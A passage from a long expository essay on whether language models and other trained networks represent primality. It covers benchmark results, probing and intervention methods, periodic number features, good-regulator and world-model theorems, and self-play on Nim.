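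This pattern suggests that the models recognised famous primes, or numbers written in that form, instead of testing the numbers for primality. Rahman used the systems' ordinary web applications and did not control whether they ran code, so the scores can't show how much the models could do without running code.

A later test used numbers of up to eight digits. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) mainly studied whether some models could predict others' mistakes, but first had six models answer 100 mathematical questions. The percentages imply that 34 of these were yes-or-no questions about primes, divisibility and perfect squares. DeepSeek R1 got 91.2 per cent of the yes-or-no questions right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.2 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 85.3 per cent, so each model was one question behind the one before. Two weaker models, Gemma 2 2B and Claude 3 Haiku, scored 47.1 and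 44.1 per cent, no better than guessing.

The three stronger models did better on questions with numerical answers, and DeepSeek R1 got them all right. Seven of the ten yes-or-no items in the 25 questions Todasco printed asked about primes, so primality may have caused many of the errors, but the study has no separate score for primes. It also used web interfaces, so its results don't separate written calculation from code.

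*BEYONDBENCH* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports that without tools, accuracy on its hardest puzzles fell by about 17 per cent for GPT-5, 28 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 48 per cent for GPT-5-nano. These puzzles include Sudoku and logic grids but not primality tests, so the figures show only that tool access can change a model's score a great deal.

There seem to be no published primality scores for the newest models, with or without tools. The closest evidence is about multiplication, which a model would use if it worked through a primality test in writing. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check updated in June 2026, gave models seven multiplication problems, five times each. The largest problem multiplied two nine-digit numbers. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right.

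### Long calculations without tools

A model can multiply well and still fail a long primality test, because one mistake can ruin the result. Rahman and Mishra point out that if each step has some chance of error, the chance of getting every step right falls exponentially. If a model gets each step right with probability q and makes its mistakes independently, the chance that k steps are all correct is

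qᵏ

A Fermat test of a large 20-digit number takes 66 squarings. A model that gets each squaring right 99 per cent of the time would get all 66 right 52 per cent of the time, and a model with 99.9 per cent accuracy would do so 94 per cent of the time. A 300-digit number takes 996 squarings, and a model with 99.9 per cent accuracy would get them all right only 37 per cent of the time. A model that checks its work could do better than these estimates.

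The perfect multiplication scores are consistent with a substantial rate of such errors. A model that got 8 per cent of products wrong would still get 35 right in a row about one time in twenty. At that error rate, it would complete the 29 squarings for a large nine-digit number without a mistake only about 9 per cent of the time.

The amount of writing is also a problem. For a 300-digit number, the remainders alone would take up about 300,000 digits, not counting the working. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that leading models, including o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not solve tasks that are easy but tedious for people once the tasks were long enough. These results may not predict how newer models would do on primes.

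Measuring accuracy at different number lengths would be straightforward. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of automatically generated problems, already includes tasks on counting primes and finding prime factors, with adjustable difficulty. A tester could draw random primes, and composites without small factors, at lengths such as 4, 8, 12 and 20 digits, then give a model the same numbers with reasoning off, with reasoning on, and with code.

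Separate scores at each length would also give clues about the model's method. A mistake in the Fermat test almost always gives a final value other than 1, so it makes a prime look composite but rarely the reverse. In trial division, missing a factor makes a composite look prime, as happened with 4,323. If a model rejected more primes as they got longer but still rejected nearly all composites, it might be making mistakes in repeated squaring or answering "composite" whenever a number looked hard. Checking its written remainders would help tell these apart.

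## Checking whether the concept is represented inside the network

Two different computations can give the same answers on a test. To tell them apart, researchers examine a network's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce for a given input. They usually train a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a concept from those activations. Researchers have used probes to find many kinds of concept, including chess concepts in the game-playing program AlphaZero.

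### Training a probe

To probe for primality, we run the network on a few thousand numbers, record the activations h at one layer, and fit a logistic regression:

estimated chance that n is prime = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b but leaves the network unchanged.

Testing on held-out numbers is essential for a probe because activations are long lists of values, which makes overfitting easy. The probe in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of how language models respond to conflicts of values, had 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, so it could fit the examples perfectly even if the labels meant nothing. The study's safeguards suit any concept. It scored the probe only on examples left out of training, then repeated the whole procedure 200 times for each layer with shuffled labels, and required the real score to beat the shuffled ones.

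A control task checks whether the probe has memorised which numbers are prime. It could do this if the same numbers appear in its training and test sets, even in different sentences. If we give each number a random colour and the probe predicts colours as well as it predicts primality, it has probably memorised both.

We should also train the same kind of probe on the raw digits and on a copy of the network with random weights. If these probes do as well as the one trained on the original network, training the network has not made primality any easier for this kind of probe to detect.

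The probe has to be simple. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) recovered the value of a number from its embedding, the vector that represents a token at the start of the network, with very high accuracy in almost every model. A powerful enough probe could run trial division on that value and identify primes even if the network had computed nothing about them.

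### Composites that match the primes

Labelling a number prime whenever it is odd and doesn't end in 5 scores about 84 per cent on a test with equal numbers of primes and random composites between 1,000 and 20,000. A "prime" probe with that score may be detecting only this property. To check, we can pair each prime with a composite that has the same length, the same last digit and no small factor.

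| Prime | Matched composite |
|---|---|
| 7,883 | 7,913 = 41 × 193 |
| 7,901 | 7,921 = 89 × 89 |
| 7,907 | 7,957 = 73 × 109 |
| 7,919 | 7,979 = 79 × 101 |

A probe that reads the last digit gives the same answer for both numbers in a pair, so it scores 50 per cent. So does a probe that detects every prime divisor up to 37.

Testing a probe on easier composites, grouped by their smallest prime factor, shows which divisors it detects. The last-digit probe accepts every composite whose smallest prime factor is 7 or more, and four in five of those whose smallest is 3. If a probe rejects the multiples of 3 but accepts composites whose smallest prime factor is 7 or more, it is also using something like the digit sum.

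A probe may score low on the matched pairs because the activations contain information only about small divisors, or because the probe learned to use the last digit, the easiest cue in its own training set. Training a new probe on matched pairs helps to tell which explanation is right.

### Changing the activations

A successful probe shows that information is present, but as *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) points out, it does not show that the model uses it. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), for example, language models were poor at stating which of two numbers in different notations was larger, even though their activations contained information about the comparison. Tuning the models to represent comparisons better also improved their stated answers.

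To test whether a network uses a representation, researchers change the representation and see what happens to the output. They can remove part of the activations (ablation) or copy in activations from a run on another input (patching).

The factor-finder that an AI agent wrote for Mehta and colleagues shows what a clear result would look like. If we silence its unit for 89, it labels 7,921 prime, but its answers for 7,917 and 7,919 don't change. An explanation of a trained network should make predictions this specific.

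It is better to change only the direction that the probe found than to copy all the activations from a run on 7,919 into a run on 7,921, because the full activations also carry the last digit, the size of the number and much else. The effect can then be compared with that of an equally large change in a random direction. Even then, the result concerns only whatever the probe reads. If both the probe and the network rely on small divisors, the intervention will change the answers even if the network does not represent primality, so the matched pairs are still necessary.

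AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published in 2025, compared methods of detecting and controlling concepts in language models. Methods based on activations did best at detection. One of the best and simplest subtracts the average activations for texts without a concept from the average for texts with it. However, an ordinary prompt beat all of them at controlling what a model writes, so how well a method detects a concept is a poor guide to how well it can control it.

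AxBench tested concepts that appear in a text's wording, so its scores may not carry over to properties that must be computed, such as primality. The difference between the network's average activations for primes and for composites would strongly reflect the last digit.

### Adding on a circle

Networks that work with remainders often represent numbers as points on a circle, as Pozdnyakov's encoding does. For a period T, the number n has the coordinates cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T). With T = 7, the number 7,917 is at the starting point and 7,919 is two-sevenths of the way round.

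To test for a particular remainder r, a network can use the identity

cos(2π(n − r)/T) = cos(2πn/T) cos(2πr/T) + sin(2πn/T) sin(2πr/T)

The left side is 1 if n has remainder r and smaller otherwise. Since r is fixed, the right side is a weighted sum of the two coordinates, which a simple probe or the next layer can calculate.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found a network that does arithmetic this way. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network fitted those pairs early but became accurate on the others only after about 10,000 rounds of training. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

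The trained network turns the inputs a and b into points on several circles. It multiplies their coordinates in a way that adds the angles, which gives the point for a + b. For each possible answer c, it then adds up cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The total is highest when c is the correct remainder.

A single value of k would leave little margin for error. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. With all five values of k weighted equally, the wrong answer totals about 1.4 and the correct answer totals 5.

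Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70 per cent. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 hidden units with values calculated from formulas, and accuracy did not change. These results are much stronger evidence than a probe alone could give.

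The result does not extend to every network that learns the task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that other training settings have produced different circuits. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the periodic features develop from random starting weights, but it studies a two-layer network without attention.

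### Periodic features in language models

In 2024, Tianyi Zhou, Deqing Fu and colleagues found similar features in language models trained on ordinary text. The embeddings of whole numbers had strong components with periods 2, 5 and 10, and the models used periodic features when adding. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark described the representation as a helix. A number's position along the helix reflects its size, and its angles around the helix reflect its remainders when divided by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Their interventions indicated that the models used the helix for addition. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports wave-like representations in six models when numbers appeared in ordinary sentences.

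Yan's *Addition in Four Movements* used probes to follow addition through the layers of an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The probes could read the sums of individual digits and the carries in the middle layers, but could read the digits of the result only in later layers.

But a periodic pattern does not guarantee that a probe can recover the remainder. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of network on the same text. An LSTM, an older design that processes one token at a time, had a stronger period-10 component than a transformer, but a probe on the LSTM's embeddings identified last digits no better than chance.

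They proved that this can happen with a simple construction. Place each number from 0 to 999 on a line at

5 × (last digit) + B × (the number without its last digit)

If B is 0.03, the numbers ending in 3 lie between 15 and 18 and those ending in 4 start at 20, so a linear classifier separates them perfectly. If B is 31, the numbers ending in 3 are spread along the whole line, mixed with numbers that have every other ending, and no linear classifier can be right more than 10.9 per cent of the time. The component with period 10 is equally strong for both values of B.

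The frequency of numbers in the training text can produce the periodic pattern. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with a random one, preserving only how often each number occurred, the periodic components remained but the probes' accuracy fell to chance. Round numbers are more common in text, which is enough to create a pattern with period 10.

They also probed the embeddings of numbers below 1,000 in eight existing models. The table gives scores for five of them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

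| Model | Remainder for 2 | For 3 | For 5 | For 7 | For 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.4 | −3.5 | 98.5 | −9.4 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100.0 | 34.3 | 99.7 | −7.1 | 99.8 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 5.7 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | −10.2 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 84.4 | 99.9 |

The remainders for 2, 5 and 10, which depend only on the last digit, were readable in every model. The remainder for 7 was readable only in DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest of the eight, whose score of 84.4 corresponds to an accuracy of about 87 per cent. Fu and colleagues also probed the middle layers of the other seven models using numbers up to 999,999, and again could read the remainder for 7 no better than chance. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody had asked them to test divisibility, so newer models might represent more remainders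 when given a divisibility question.

The number base matters here, as it did in Charton's work on common divisors. Probes could read remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 from transformers that Fu and colleagues trained to add in base 10, and remainders on division by 3, 5 and 15 from those trained in base 15. In base 16, the probes did no better than chance.

### From remainders to primes

The remainders after division by 2, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 give only a number's last three digits, which are not enough to identify primes. For example, 6,919, which is 11 × 17 × 37, ends in the same three digits as the prime 7,919. Adding the remainder after division by 3 rules out more composites, but not 7,921, which is 89 × 89.

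A few remainders can still produce a high score, as they did for Lee and Kim's network. On a test with equal numbers of primes and composites from 100 to 999, a rule that rejects only the multiples of 2, 3 and 5 is about 94 per cent accurate. The embeddings of Llama-3-8B contain all three remainders this rule uses, so a "prime" probe could reach the same score without finding any representation of primality.

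With enough remainders, a probe could even be perfect. For an odd prime p, the expression

(1/p) × [1 + 2 × the sum of cos(2πkn/p) for k from 1 to (p − 1)/2]

is 1 if p divides n and 0 otherwise. Dividing 1 + cos(πn) by 2 does the same for p = 2. Adding up these values for the 25 primes below 100 gives 0 for every prime between 100 and 10,000 and at least 1 for every composite. The total is a weighted sum of 518 cosines, so a linear probe could learn it. If a network's activations contained all these cosines, the probe would score 100 per cent, but the probe would be the one combining the divisibility tests. We would still have to intervene to find out whether the network also combined them.

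### Direct probes for primality

Ryskina and Knight (2021), in *Learning Mathematical Properties of Integers*, probed for primality in embeddings, not in a language model's later layers. They trained the embeddings on about 300,000 sequences from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. They then trained probes on the numbers from 1 to 1,000 and tested them on 1,001 to 2,000, where always answering "composite" scores 87 per cent.

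The primality probe scored 100 per cent, rounded to the nearest whole number, with embeddings from a method called FastText. It scored 95 per cent with embeddings from an LSTM, close to the 94 per cent for a rule that rejects multiples of the primes up to 13. Its score with embeddings that other researchers had trained on English text was no higher than the score for always answering "composite".

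One version of FastText also scored perfectly without access to the digits, so a perfect score does not mean that anything tested the numbers for primality. That version could learn only from which numbers appear near each other, and the encyclopedia has many sequences made up of primes. The numbers from 1,001 to 2,000 were new to the probe but were already in the embeddings' training data. The embeddings work like a lookup table, and in the version without digits, a number missing from the training data has no vector to probe.

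No one seems to have published a probe for primality in the hidden layers of a current language model. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features inside models, lists a feature in the small model Pythia-70M with the label "the term 'prime' related to prime numbers or prime attributes". That label, written by another language model, describes a response to the word rather than the property. A feature for the property would have to be active for the prime 7,919 and inactive for the composite 7,921 in texts that don't mention primes.

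### A network and the Mestre–Nagao sum

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, looked for a known piece of number theory inside a trained network. The network classified elliptic curves, given by equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b, by rank. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many points with rational coordinates, while a curve of rank 1 has infinitely many, all of which can be built from one point and a finite set of others.

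For most primes p, the trace a_p is p + 1 minus the number of points on the curve when all arithmetic uses remainders on division by p. The Mestre–Nagao sum combines the traces for primes below some limit B:

S = (1/ln B) × the sum of a_p × (ln p)/p

As B grows, S should approach 1/2 minus the rank, so S separates rank 0 from rank 1. *Ranks of elliptic curves and deep neural networks* (2022) notes that this result assumes the limit exists and a version of the Riemann hypothesis holds for the curve.

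Konda trained 50 two-layer transformers on the first 128 terms of each curve's sequence of traces, which includes terms at composite positions as well as prime ones. The networks averaged 98.7 per cent accuracy on curves of rank 0 and 99.5 per cent on curves of rank 1. Many test curves had close relatives in the training set, but the network that Konda studied in detail was 98.9 per cent accurate on the test curves that had none.

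Konda took the hidden unit in that network that best separated the ranks and fitted a formula to its input. The formula's weights had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the Mestre–Nagao weights and an ordinary correlation of 0.952. Konda concluded that the model had rediscovered the heuristic.

These correlations cannot show that the unit learned the factor ln p. The network received each trace already divided by 2√p, so a unit that simply added up its inputs would have weights proportional to 1/√p on the original traces. Over the 31 primes below 128, such weights have a rank correlation above 0.999 with the Mestre–Nagao weights and an ordinary correlation of 0.97, both higher than the figures for Konda's unit. The unit does still seem to compute a weighted total of this general kind.

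There is also less evidence from interventions than there is for modular addition. Konda measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen curve of one rank scores higher than a randomly chosen curve of the other. A probe using 20 selected hidden units reached 0.992, but the same units combined with the network's own output weights reached only 0.956. The complete network exceeded 0.999, so it must also rely on units outside the selected 20.

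The trace for 11 received the most attention, but patching it (replacing its activations) had little effect. Patching the trace for 31 had the largest effect, although that trace received almost no attention.

All 50 networks gave more attention to prime positions than to composite ones, but this does not mean that they could test numbers for primality. The traces at composite positions are determined by those at prime positions, so the prime positions carry the independent information. Every curve used the same 128 positions, and a network could learn how useful each one was without learning a rule that applied to other positions, such as 7,919.

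A curve's rank is a property of its rational points, and the Mestre–Nagao sum only estimates it. *Improving elliptic curve rank classification using multi-value and learned Mestre-Nagao sums* (2025) treats the sum as a heuristic and uses machine learning to improve it. Konda's network is therefore better described as having a good estimator of rank than as having the concept of rank. It was accurate on curves of rank 0 and 1 whose conductor, a measure of a curve's complexity, was at most 10,000. For a curve of rank 2, the sum should approach −3/2, which is even further from the value for rank 0 than the −1/2 expected for rank 1. A network with only two possible answers would probably label that curve as rank 1.

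## What trained controllers learn to distinguish

Konda's network had to label every curve, and training penalised each wrong label. A trained controller is rewarded for its actions instead, so telling two situations apart can increase its reward only if they call for different actions.

The parcel robot earns reward for dropping prime-numbered parcels into one bin, so it has to treat the prime 7,919 differently from 7,921. It can treat 7,917 and 7,921 alike, because both belong in the other bin and the reward doesn't depend on their factors. If all heavy parcels go into a third bin, the robot can ignore the numbers on them.

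A reward can favour a robot that makes mistakes. Suppose the parcels carry random numbers below one million and the robot earns a point for each one it sorts correctly. The rule that rejects multiples of any prime up to 97 is right 95.8 per cent of the time. If an exact test takes twice as long, a robot that uses it earns 500 points in the time the cruder robot earns 958. The exact test would be the better choice only if the penalty for each mistake were at least about 11 points.

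### When good control requires a model

Some theorists have argued that good control requires more than a few useful distinctions. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that responds to the state S of a system with an action R. Together, S and R determine an outcome Z. They counted regulation as successful if it made the entropy of the outcome,

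H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

as low as possible, which means that the outcome varies as little as possible.

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to a given state in the same way. If a regulator sometimes brings about outcome A and sometimes outcome B in the same state, it is not optimal, because shifting its choices towards whichever outcome is more common overall would lower the entropy of the outcomes. If two responses to a state lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop one and become simpler. Its action is then a function of the state, and Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system. They acknowledged that other regulators could do equally well without being models, but only by being needlessly complex.

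This is a very weak sense of "model". If the outcome is the bin a parcel lands in, a robot that drops every parcel into the same bin achieves zero entropy, although it doesn't distinguish between parcels. If the outcome is whether the parcel lands in the right bin, a robot that is always wrong does as well as one that is always right. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, more than 1,700 works cite the 1970 paper, but readers dispute whether it shows what its title claims.

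Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, pointed out that the proof also gives the regulator the exact state of the system, so it has nothing to reconstruct. His repaired version has four conditions:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions, in the sense of maximising expected utility.
- Information arrives in two stages, and the regulator must store what it needs from the first.
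- It stores as little as it can without making worse decisions.
- The second stage can set many different tasks. Whenever two first-stage observations imply different probabilities for the state of the system, at least one task calls for different actions after them.

Under these conditions, the stored information must be equivalent to the full set of probabilities for the system's state, given the first observation, which is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by a model. A later proof in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the original theorem to outcomes that depend partly on chance.

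Suppose the robot scans a number from 2 to 120, stores something about it, and only then receives an instruction. If the instruction is always to sort primes from composites, one stored bit is enough. If it is to sort numbers above k from the rest, and k can be any value in the range, the robot must keep all 119 numbers apart, which takes about seven bits. Those bits determine whether the number is prime, but the task doesn't require the robot to work that out. Wentworth's theorem is about the information a regulator keeps, not what it computes from it.

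*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about agents that pursue many goals. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other. The agent always sees the current state, follows a fixed rule without random choices, and has at least two actions, whose effects have fixed probabilities. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a gate, pushing it and finding it open, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

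The agent's choices then reveal the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, suppose a gate opens on 30 per cent of pushes. We ask the agent to push it 50 times and to show by its first action whether it is aiming for at most k openings or more than k. A perfect agent picks the likelier result, so it aims for more than 14 openings when k is 14, but for at most 15 when k is 15. The switch at 15 out of 50 gives an estimate of 0.3. This goal has a depth of 101, so the formula's error bound is about 0.065, or 0.092 if the agent succeeds only half as often as a perfect agent.

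The result doesn't apply to agents that look only one step ahead, because Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can achieve its goals perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered the probabilities with a small average error, even from agents that failed completely at some goals. They stress that the theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

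*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments that they see only in part. Cifuentes considered whether an agent could avoid learning about its surroundings by acting at random, and compared this to the Miller–Rabin primality test, which uses random choices and needs simpler mathematics than the exact test of Agrawal and colleagues. For agents that choose at random, the theorem applies only if they succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent, and the estimate it guarantees is less accurate.

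Suppose parcels numbered 2 to 120 circulate endlessly and a lamp lights whenever the robot puts a prime in the correct bin. A robot that is competent at every goal involving the lamp must encode, for each of the 119 parcels, whether the lamp will light. The outcome is certain each time, so P is 0 or 1 and the formula allows no error. A table with 119 entries would meet this requirement, and so would the rule that checks divisibility only by 2, 3, 5 and 7, but neither has to be right about larger numbers.

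*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also notes that a world model doesn't need to capture every aspect of the environment. In a board game, the rules are a perfect model of what each move does to the board, but they don't directly show who is winning.

### Nim and its parities

Nim shows how large that gap can be. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Charles Bouton published a complete solution in 1901.

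The solution depends on the nim-sum. To find it, write the heap sizes in binary and record, for each column, whether the number of ones is odd (1) or even (0). With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the calculation is:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

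The player to move can win exactly when the nim-sum is not zero. Here the only winning move is to take the whole heap of 9, which leaves 1, 3, 5 and 7 and makes every column even. Any reply changes one heap, so it makes at least one column odd. The first player can then make every column even again by reducing a heap that has a 1 in the highest odd column. An empty board also has a nim-sum of zero, so the player who keeps restoring zero takes the last counter.

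With heaps of 1, 2, 4, 4 and 3, the nim-sum is zero because the two 4s cancel, and 1 and 2 together cancel the 3. The player to move will lose against correct play.

With the last heap hidden, the four visible heaps have a nim-sum of 3, so the player to move loses if the hidden heap holds three counters and can win if it holds any other number. A controller that receives only the four visible heaps as input cannot distinguish these cases.

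### Learning Nim by self-play

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its policy network gives each legal move a prior probability, and its value network estimates who is winning. A search then explores possible continuations. At each position, it follows the move a with the highest score

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

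Q(a) is the average result found so far after move a, P(a) is the move's prior probability, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all moves, and c controls how much the search explores. Training then adjusts the policy network towards the moves the search preferred and the value network towards the actual results of the games.

Zhou and Riis built a program of this kind for Nim and described it in *Impartial Games* (2022, revised January 2026). Games started with five, six or seven heaps, with 1 counter in the first, 3 in the second, 5 in the third and so on. Both networks shared an LSTM layer with 128 units, which can in principle track parity. The input had a 1 for each counter still on the board, a 0 for each counter removed and a −1 between heaps.

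The table compares the three boards. We can calculate the share of winnable positions from the nim-sum.

| | 5 heaps | 6 heaps | 7 heaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible positions | 3,840 | 46,080 | 645,120 |
| Search simulations per move | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Positions that the player to move can win | 90.0% | 92.5% | 93.6% |
| Value network's accuracy | about 90% | over 60% | about 50% |
| Policy network, compared with random moves | much better | somewhat better | almost the same |

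Zhou and Riis interpreted 90 per cent accuracy as success on the smallest board and 50 per cent as random guessing on the largest. But they tested the five-heap network on every possible position, and a rule that always answered "win" would also score 90 per cent. The network did better than that rule in at least one familiar case, correctly judging that 1, 3, 5, 7 was lost for the player to move. Without separate scores for won and lost positions, though, the overall accuracy doesn't show that the network had learned the nim-sum.

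The seven-heap network did far worse than always answering "win", if its 10,000 random test positions were typical of the board. Self-play is a likely cause. The players alternate and one of them wins, so about half the positions in each game are labelled "win" and half "loss". While the players are still weak, these labels mostly reflect who blundered last. Zhou and Riis had found earlier that even a modest share of wrong labels can stop a network from learning parity. Without a good value network, the program plays badly and produces more wrong labels.

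The search could not always make up for a bad prior. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven from the 9. The policy network gave a probability of 97.4 per cent to taking eight, which loses. The value network correctly rated this move as bad, but the search still failed to choose the winning move after more than four million simulations. The published percentages imply that it tried the winning move only once in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in all.

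On a six-heap board with 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10 counters, the policy network again favoured losing moves, but less strongly, and the search had settled on the winning move by 65,536 simulations. At the start of the seven-heap game, the priors were nearly equal for all 49 moves, and Zhou and Riis reported that the search found none of the three winning ones. However, one of the three moves they tracked is listed wrongly, through a misprint or a mistake, since the winning move in the heap of 9 is to take three counters, not seven. Their figures therefore show the failure for only two winning moves.

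### Is parity to blame?

In one of two control experiments on the five-heap board, Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with lookup tables and kept the rest of the program the same. The tables for moves and for values both reached about 80 per cent accuracy. The move table scored about twice as high as the policy network, so self-play could produce useful training data on a board this small. The value table was no better than the value network, and always answering "win" would have been more accurate than the table.

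In the other experiment, Zhou and Riis changed the rules so that one player could take counters only from the heaps of 1, 5 and 9, and the other only from the heaps of 3 and 7. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time and outlast the opponent. The policy network learned this within ten rounds of training. They concluded that parity, rather than the encoding, was the obstacle in ordinary Nim.

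The second experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the modified game removes much more than parity. A player who always takes one counter from any available heap doesn't have to compare positions, so almost any encoding would work. Charton's experiments with number bases showed that an encoding can make one rule easy to learn and another hard.

In Zhou and Riis's encoding, the last binary digit of the nim-sum is the parity of all the counters on the board, up to 25 with five heaps and 49 with seven. Counters within a heap may always disappear in the same order, which would make the task easier than finding the parity of 49 arbitrary bits. But if the network received the heap sizes in binary, it would need the parity of only five or seven digits, so a test with binary heap sizes would better separate the effect of the encoding from the effect of the rule.

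Zhou and Riis also argued that hiding a small part of a Nim position removes all correlation between the visible part and the winner, whereas seeing most of a Go or chess board still gives some indication of who will win. Their claim is true of a single parity, but too strong for the Nim boards they used. With five heaps, only the last can hold eight or more counters. If it does, no other heap can cancel its 1 in the binary eights column, so the player to move can win whatever the other heaps contain. A network could learn this rule from the last heap alone, and the rule determines the winner in a fifth of all positions.

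Zhou and Riis wanted to show that the problem extended beyond Nim, so they tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, on a chess position built to imitate a small Nim game. Its policy network gave a probability of 50.4 per cent to a losing pawn move and 20.7 per cent to the winning one. But its value network gave the winning move a 90.3 per cent chance of success, and the search corrected the choice after examining three positions. This is a single constructed example, and only the policy network got it wrong.

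### Champions and experts

A defender of self-play can reply that a program doesn't need to evaluate every position correctly, because it can search during play and avoid positions it handles badly. Zhou and Riis's distinction between two levels of mastery makes this reply more precise. A champion gets the best possible result against any opponent from the standard starting position, while an expert finds the best move in every legal position.

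A champion and an expert can need to know very different amounts. Suppose a Nim game starts with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap. Every later move takes a single counter and leaves no decisions to make, so a champion needs to know only that first move. An expert must also know what to do if the heap of two is still there after some of the single counters have gone. With 57 single counters left, the right move is to take one counter from the larger heap, and with 58 it is to take both. An expert therefore has to compute the parity of up to 100 bits.

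The Nim programs had some of the champion's skills. At the start of the five-heap game, the policy network gave a probability of 97.9 per cent to the winning move, and with six heaps it gave 92.8 per cent to one of the three winning moves. The programs' ratings also rose during training, although the seven-heap program stopped improving after about 420 rounds. But these ratings came only from matches against earlier versions of the same program, so a program could raise its rating and still lose to perfect play. Matches against a short program that computes the nim-sum would have tested this directly.

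Zhou and Riis accept that search usually makes up for errors in ordinary chess, but they cite a game against the program Stockfish in which Leela Chess Zero missed a forced checkmate in five moves after examining more than a million positions. In a summary from Queen Mary University of London, Riis said that strong performance alone does not prove that a system has learned the underlying principle. The university added that the results don't diminish what self-play has achieved in chess and Go.

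### Showing the previous position

Riis later proposed a multi-frame method, which gives the network the previous position as well as the current one. According to *NIM*, a demonstration page from Queen Mary University of London, a network given only the current position tends to stay near chance, while one given both can learn a local rule for restoring the nim-sum to zero.

Suppose a player has left heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the opponent takes two from the 7. In binary, that heap has gone from 111 to 101, so only the twos column has changed. The player can cancel the change by taking two from the 3, which leaves 1, 1, 5 and 5. The player can find this move by comparing the changed heap's old and new sizes and finding another heap that can cancel the difference, without working out the parity of a whole column.

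This works because the previous nim-sum was zero. In general,

new nim-sum = old nim-sum ⊕ old heap size ⊕ new heap size

where ⊕ means adding in binary without carrying. If the last heap had shrunk from 9 to 5 instead, the current position would still be 1, 3, 5 and 5, and taking two from the 3 would still win. But the change would now be in the eights and fours columns, and no other heap has a 1 in the eights column to cancel it. The local rule fails because the old nim-sum was not zero.

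The previous position therefore gives the network a parity calculation that is already done, much as remainders give a prime classifier part of the division. Using it is legitimate in a real game, since players see the previous position. It can keep a champion on a winning path, but it doesn't let a network judge an arbitrary position that has no history or follows mistakes.

### A game that requires factoring

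Earning a reward can also require a calculation for which nobody knows a fast method. *Searching for Primes* (Crasmaru, 2026) introduces a one-player game in which every solution reveals two factors of a number. Tokens sit on a square board. Each token is worth a power of 2 that depends on its diagonal, and the values add up to the number. The player can slide a token along its diagonal or replace it with two tokens on the next diagonal, each worth half as much, so the total never changes. The game ends when all the occupied columns have the same pattern of tokens. The occupied rows then give one factor in binary, and the occupied columns give the other.

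For 143 on a 4 × 4 board, the seven starting tokens are worth 64, 32, 32, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Splitting one 32 into two 16s, and then one 16 into two 8s, gives nine tokens. After three slides, they occupy rows worth 1, 2 and 8 and columns worth 8, 4 and 1. Adding the row values and the column values separately gives the factors, 11 and 13.

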